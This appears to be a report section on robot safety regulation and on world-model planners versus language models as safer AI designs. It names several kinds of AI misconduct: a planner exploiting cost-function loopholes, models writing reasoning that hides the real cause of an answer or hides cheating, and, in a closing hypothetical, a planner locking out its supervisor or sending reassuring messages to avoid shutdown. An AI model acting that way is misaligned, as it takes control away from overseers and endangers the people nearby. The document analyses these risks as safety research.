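Liability law gives suppliers a stronger incentive. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the robot maker and from the supplier of a defective component, without proving that either was careless. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by updates under their control. The injured person must still show that the product was defective, although a court can presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Compensation comes only after an injury, and a supplier with few assets may be unable to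 pay.

### Binding rules now, or later?

People who want binding rules now can point out that bystanders did not choose the risk and that customers can't judge a robot's control policy by watching a demonstration. Voluntary standards also let a careless manufacturer undercut one that pays for tests. Shipments of humanoids are growing so fast that many could be in use before the ISO standards are ready. The Machinery Regulation suggests that binding law need not wait for technical details, because it states what the manufacturer must achieve but not how.

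The argument for waiting is that detailed rules can require the wrong design. A rule that every robot must cut its power in an emergency would suit a factory arm but make a humanoid fall. There is also no agreed measure of exposure for humanoids, so a legal limit on injuries would be largely arbitrary. The EU set its AI requirements before the supporting standards existed, then postponed them partly because the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

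Peggy Johnson, the head of Agility Robotics, wants American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique notes that this would also benefit her company, which could help shape the standards before regulators set them.

These objections are good reasons to delay detailed design rules and numerical limits. They are much weaker against mandatory reporting of injuries, software versions and hours of operation near people, which would produce the evidence regulators are waiting for. The Machinery Regulation already requires some of these records, but authorities may use the decision logs it requires only to check conformity, so the logs will not become public accident statistics.

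The Commission can also add humanoids to the list of machines that a notified body must assess. To do so, it must find that they pose a serious inherent risk and that there is a further problem, such as missing standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment. Walking humanoids probably meet the second condition already. To judge the first, the Commission must consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and few humanoids have worked near people for that long.

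## Would a planner with an explicit world model be safer than a language model?

Regulators and safety engineers mostly have to work with a learned policy as its developers built it. Some researchers want developers to change the design so that, before every action, the system makes a prediction that somebody can check. Richens and colleagues proved that a capable enough agent's behaviour already determines a world model, so the dispute is largely about whether engineers can extract the predictions in time to use them. LeCun proposes a planner with guardrails built into the objective it minimises. David Dalrymple and colleagues propose proofs based on a world model. Yoshua Bengio proposes a predictor without goals that judges the actions of other systems.

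### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's 2022 research programme contained the design that he now calls objective-driven AI. A world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to, cost functions score those states, and the planner searches for the actions that

minimise C + λG

Here C is the task cost, which is low when the predicted states achieve the goal. G is the guardrail cost, which is high when those states are dangerous, and λ sets the weight given to G. Some costs are fixed, so learning cannot change them. V-JEPA 2-AC already plans by minimising a task cost, the distance to a goal image, but it has no guardrail costs.

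Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but a clever prompt can sometimes overcome that training. In LeCun's design, a prompt can change C but not G. The planner calculates G for every plan it considers, whatever the user types.

Suppose a robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to a table while a child plays on the floor. C is the number of seconds until the pot reaches the table, and G is the predicted number of seconds the robot spends within a metre of the child.

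| Plan | C | G | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past the child | 8 | 3 | 11 | 23 |
| Go around the table | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Wait for the child to leave | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With λ = 1, the robot carries the soup past the child because the time it saves outweighs the danger. Designers can prevent this by raising λ or by forbidding any plan with G above zero. If they forbid such plans, they also have to decide what the robot should do when no plan is allowed, for example when the child runs up to it.

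The cost function can also omit something that matters. G measures the robot's distance from the child, not the soup's. If the software counts a pot on a low stool beside the table as delivered, a plan that leaves it there after 7 seconds and backs away scores better than all three plans listed in the table, and the child can then pull the pot over. A better world model would not help, because the error is in the cost function rather than the prediction.

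A stronger planner is more likely to find such a loophole. If one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in the costs, a planner that compares 10 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A planner that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it if it scores best.

LeCun has compared guardrails to laws, which also shape behaviour by attaching penalties to it. Legislators close loopholes as people find them, and engineers could do the same. Without retraining the world model, they could penalise plans that leave hot liquid within a child's reach. Changing one behaviour of a language model usually takes further training, which may affect other behaviours. This is an advantage for the planner, but engineers learn about many loopholes only after a machine has used them.

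The guardrail also fails if the latent state no longer tracks the child, just as the planner's latent state stopped tracking the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. In that case, raising λ would not help.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues, presents a more demanding approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a formal specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or an upper bound on the risk, which other people can check.

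Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Nora Ammann has since taken over. One example of a specification in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI can search for a proof that the specification is met, and a much smaller program that people trust can check the proof.

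One kind of proof uses a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. The verifier checks three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- Whatever state the machine is in, its next action does not raise the expected value of V.

If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most the value of V at the start. For example, if V starts at 0.001, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%. A 1% chance would raise the expected value of V to at least 0.01, which the third condition rules out. Finding a suitable V for a complicated machine can be very hard, so researchers train neural networks to propose one, and the verifier rejects any proposal that doesn't meet the conditions.

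The limit applies to the world model, and the real risk can be higher:

P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + Tε

T is the number of steps, and ε is the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot causes harm at most once in a million hours in the model. The robot takes 10 steps per second, so T is 36,000 for one hour, and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed limit for the real robot is then about 3.6% per hour. To keep it near one in a million, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and nobody can measure the errors of a model of a kitchen that precisely. The calculation assumes that every error makes the model underestimate harm, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

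Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it covers what can happen. As in reachability analysis, engineers can prove that a robot is safe for a whole range of friction levels and walking speeds. Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to support this kind of uncertainty, which doesn't assign probabilities within the range. She also proposes monitors that check whether new observations fit the model, with a backup controller in case they don't. But a robot that plans for the whole range has to be more cautious. If the model allows for a child running out of any doorway, the robot may have to move very slowly past every doorway.

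A specification can leave out the same things as a cost function, such as the soup. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to review those most carefully. The programme funds research on tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

Safeguarded AI has moved away from robots and other physical machines since it began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine British teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

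That November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase to software tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, although existing projects will run to completion. Its newest grants, worth £22 million, went to eight projects on cybersecurity.

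Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyberattacks are urgent, so the change is only weak evidence that proofs about robots are impossible. But the programme ends in 2027 and will probably produce little evidence about robots by then.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. He argues that current training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, because language models learn to imitate people, who want to survive, and then get rewards for answers that please people. Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true, without preferring any outcome.

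The training data would distinguish facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor, the core of the system, would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. The Predictor would look for the best explanation of why they say it, which might be that they share a false belief.

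The other main feature is consequence-invariant training, which means developers never select or adjust the Predictor according to what its answers cause. Suppose a Predictor forecasts that a shop will run out of flour, and customers who read the forecast buy all the flour. If developers rewarded the forecast for coming true, they would teach the Predictor to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Training it only on a fixed set of existing data gives no such reward.

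This proposal departs less from language models than LeCun's does. Bengio says developers could reuse the same raw text, network designs and much of the same training technology. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a less optimistic assessment of approaches that aim for safety by design, and says most of them either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the usual way of training advanced models.

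The Predictor's first job would be to act as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero's safety case from July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describes a rule that blocks an output if

log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld) > α

Suppose a warehouse robot wants to enter an aisle, and the Predictor estimates a 1% chance of injury if the robot enters and a 0.1% chance if it waits. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, and their natural logarithms differ by about 2.3. If α = 1, the difference exceeds α and the guardrail blocks the action. The rule compares the action with its alternative because waiting can also be dangerous, for instance if the robot is blocking a fire exit.

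The main theorem in the safety case limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To calculate R_shell, we group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

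Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan has to get past 20 checks, and a Predictor has an independent 1 in 10 chance of underestimating the danger at each, the plan gets past all of them with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if one misconception causes all 20 errors, the probability is 1 in 10. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad is also small because training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause. They have not measured either number for a real system.

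The theorem also offers little protection against ordinary robot accidents. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it concerns harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. But a robot that mistakes a kneeling worker for a sack even once can injure him.

Bengio raised another objection in the interview, that a clever agent that learns separately from its guardrail could find actions the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He replied that the Predictor would also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. That helps only if these estimates are accurate for the actions a clever agent finds. Bengio also wants to build agents out of the Predictor, by asking it which actions would achieve a goal safely, so that no separate agent is searching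 for its errors. *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late. Money is now less of an obstacle, since Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in September to develop the approach (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. So far there are no published tests of a trained Scientist AI, and the safety case lists requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

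### Can people read the plan?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. If it writes "the child is near the path, but going around would take too long", a supervisor can stop the model. A planner that works in a latent state produces long lists of unlabelled numbers, and Wang and colleagues note that information about a hazard may be difficult to find in them. World models that represent objects and occupied space explicitly are easier to check, but may miss rare objects.

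A language model's written reasoning may not reflect the real reason for its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then often chose (A) for new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that penalizing a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing them down.

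A planner's predictions do determine what it does, and engineers can compare each prediction with what happened next. The difference looks like this:

| System | What a supervisor can examine | Did it determine the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a latent state | Unlabelled numbers, or pictures decoded from them | The numbers did, but the pictures may leave something out |
| Planner with explicit objects | Predicted positions and movements | Yes |
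| Policy trained in imagination | No plan while the machine is running | – |
| Language model that writes its reasoning | Sentences | Not always |

For now, written reasoning is probably better for noticing that a system has misunderstood its instructions, and an explicit map is better for noticing that the system has overlooked an obstacle. A latent plan helps little with either until someone can translate it reliably.

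Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would write readable statements that might explain the evidence, give each one a probability and calculate its answer from them. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that a worker is behind the pallet, and estimates the chance of injury as 20% if someone is there and 0.1% if not. The overall chance of injury is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 6%. A supervisor who knows that the worker has left can see that the 30% needs correcting.

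The network could still encode information that it doesn't express in any of the statements. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that his predictor might leave out some of the information it encodes but would not contradict it. A guardrail that left out the worker behind the pallet would still let the robot drive on.

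### Where an explicit model has made a system safer

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from simulation. SafeDreamer committed almost no safety violations in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must avoid hazards, even when it received only camera images. Methods that limited violations without a world model generally did worse. This is good evidence that rollouts can help a policy learn to avoid hazards. But the simulator flagged every violation for SafeDreamer, and a robot in a real kitchen would not get a signal for every near miss.

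Wilkinson and colleagues' filter also prevented most of π0.5's collisions in simulation. This result supports using an explicit model of geometry, but it isn't evidence for a learned model of everything that could go wrong. Shang and colleagues' planners used learned world models and completed far fewer tasks than π0.5. Such planners may still be safe, but robots that fail this often would be hard to sell.

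The best example outside robotics is probably ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Its developers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and calculated the best advice for each state. In simulated encounters, ACAS X had a lower risk of collision and gave fewer unnecessary alerts than the older system TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. ACAS X is much like LeCun's design, but with a model simple enough for engineers to write down. The simulations did not compare it with a learned policy or a language model.

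Ammann cites an American military research programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. This is real-world evidence that proofs can make a machine more secure, but the proofs covered the software, not the helicopter's surroundings.

Evidence from real robots and cars is weaker. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the pan of wax compared sensors and did not test a planner against a policy without a world model. Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do and have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but nobody has published the crash rate of a similar car without those predictions. Improved predictions also contributed to the school-bus fault.

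Nobody appears to have compared how often a real robot endangers people with and without an explicit world model, using the same data and tasks. The measured safety gains come mainly from simulations in which designers had already defined the hazards. LeCun's full design and Scientist AI have no comparable results yet.

### If such planners became generally capable

A better world model should prevent many ordinary accidents. For example, a robot that can predict where a child will run can stay out of the way. But a planner that can predict what people will do may also find ways to work against them. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and seek power, because doing so helps them reach that goal.

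Suppose a planner has to deliver 100 meals and gets a penalty of 1 for each meal it doesn't deliver. It predicts a 10% chance that a supervisor will switch it off after 50 meals, which adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to its expected penalty. If locking the supervisor out takes the time needed to deliver one meal, doing so adds only 1. Without a guardrail against this, the planner will lock the supervisor out. A weaker planner would not have predicted the shutdown, so it would have had no reason to.

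LeCun has long argued that intelligent machines will not want to dominate people unless somebody builds in that drive. The planner in the example has no such drive, only a task cost and an accurate prediction. Designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but a capable planner might instead send the supervisor a reassuring message. Designers would need a definition of interference that covers every method a planner could find.

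Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a planner ran a power grid, the people writing its specification might have to weigh a small chance of a blackout at a hospital against higher bills for everyone. Ammann's programme therefore also funds work on how the people affected could take part in such choices.

Misuse could become easier too. Because a planner keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, engineers can inspect and correct its guardrails, but a thief who copied the whole system could delete them. People can also remove a language model's refusals, though this usually takes further training or a well-chosen prompt. A predictor without goals has a similar weakness, because anyone with unrestricted access could ask it which action would most probably achieve a harmful aim. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety case.
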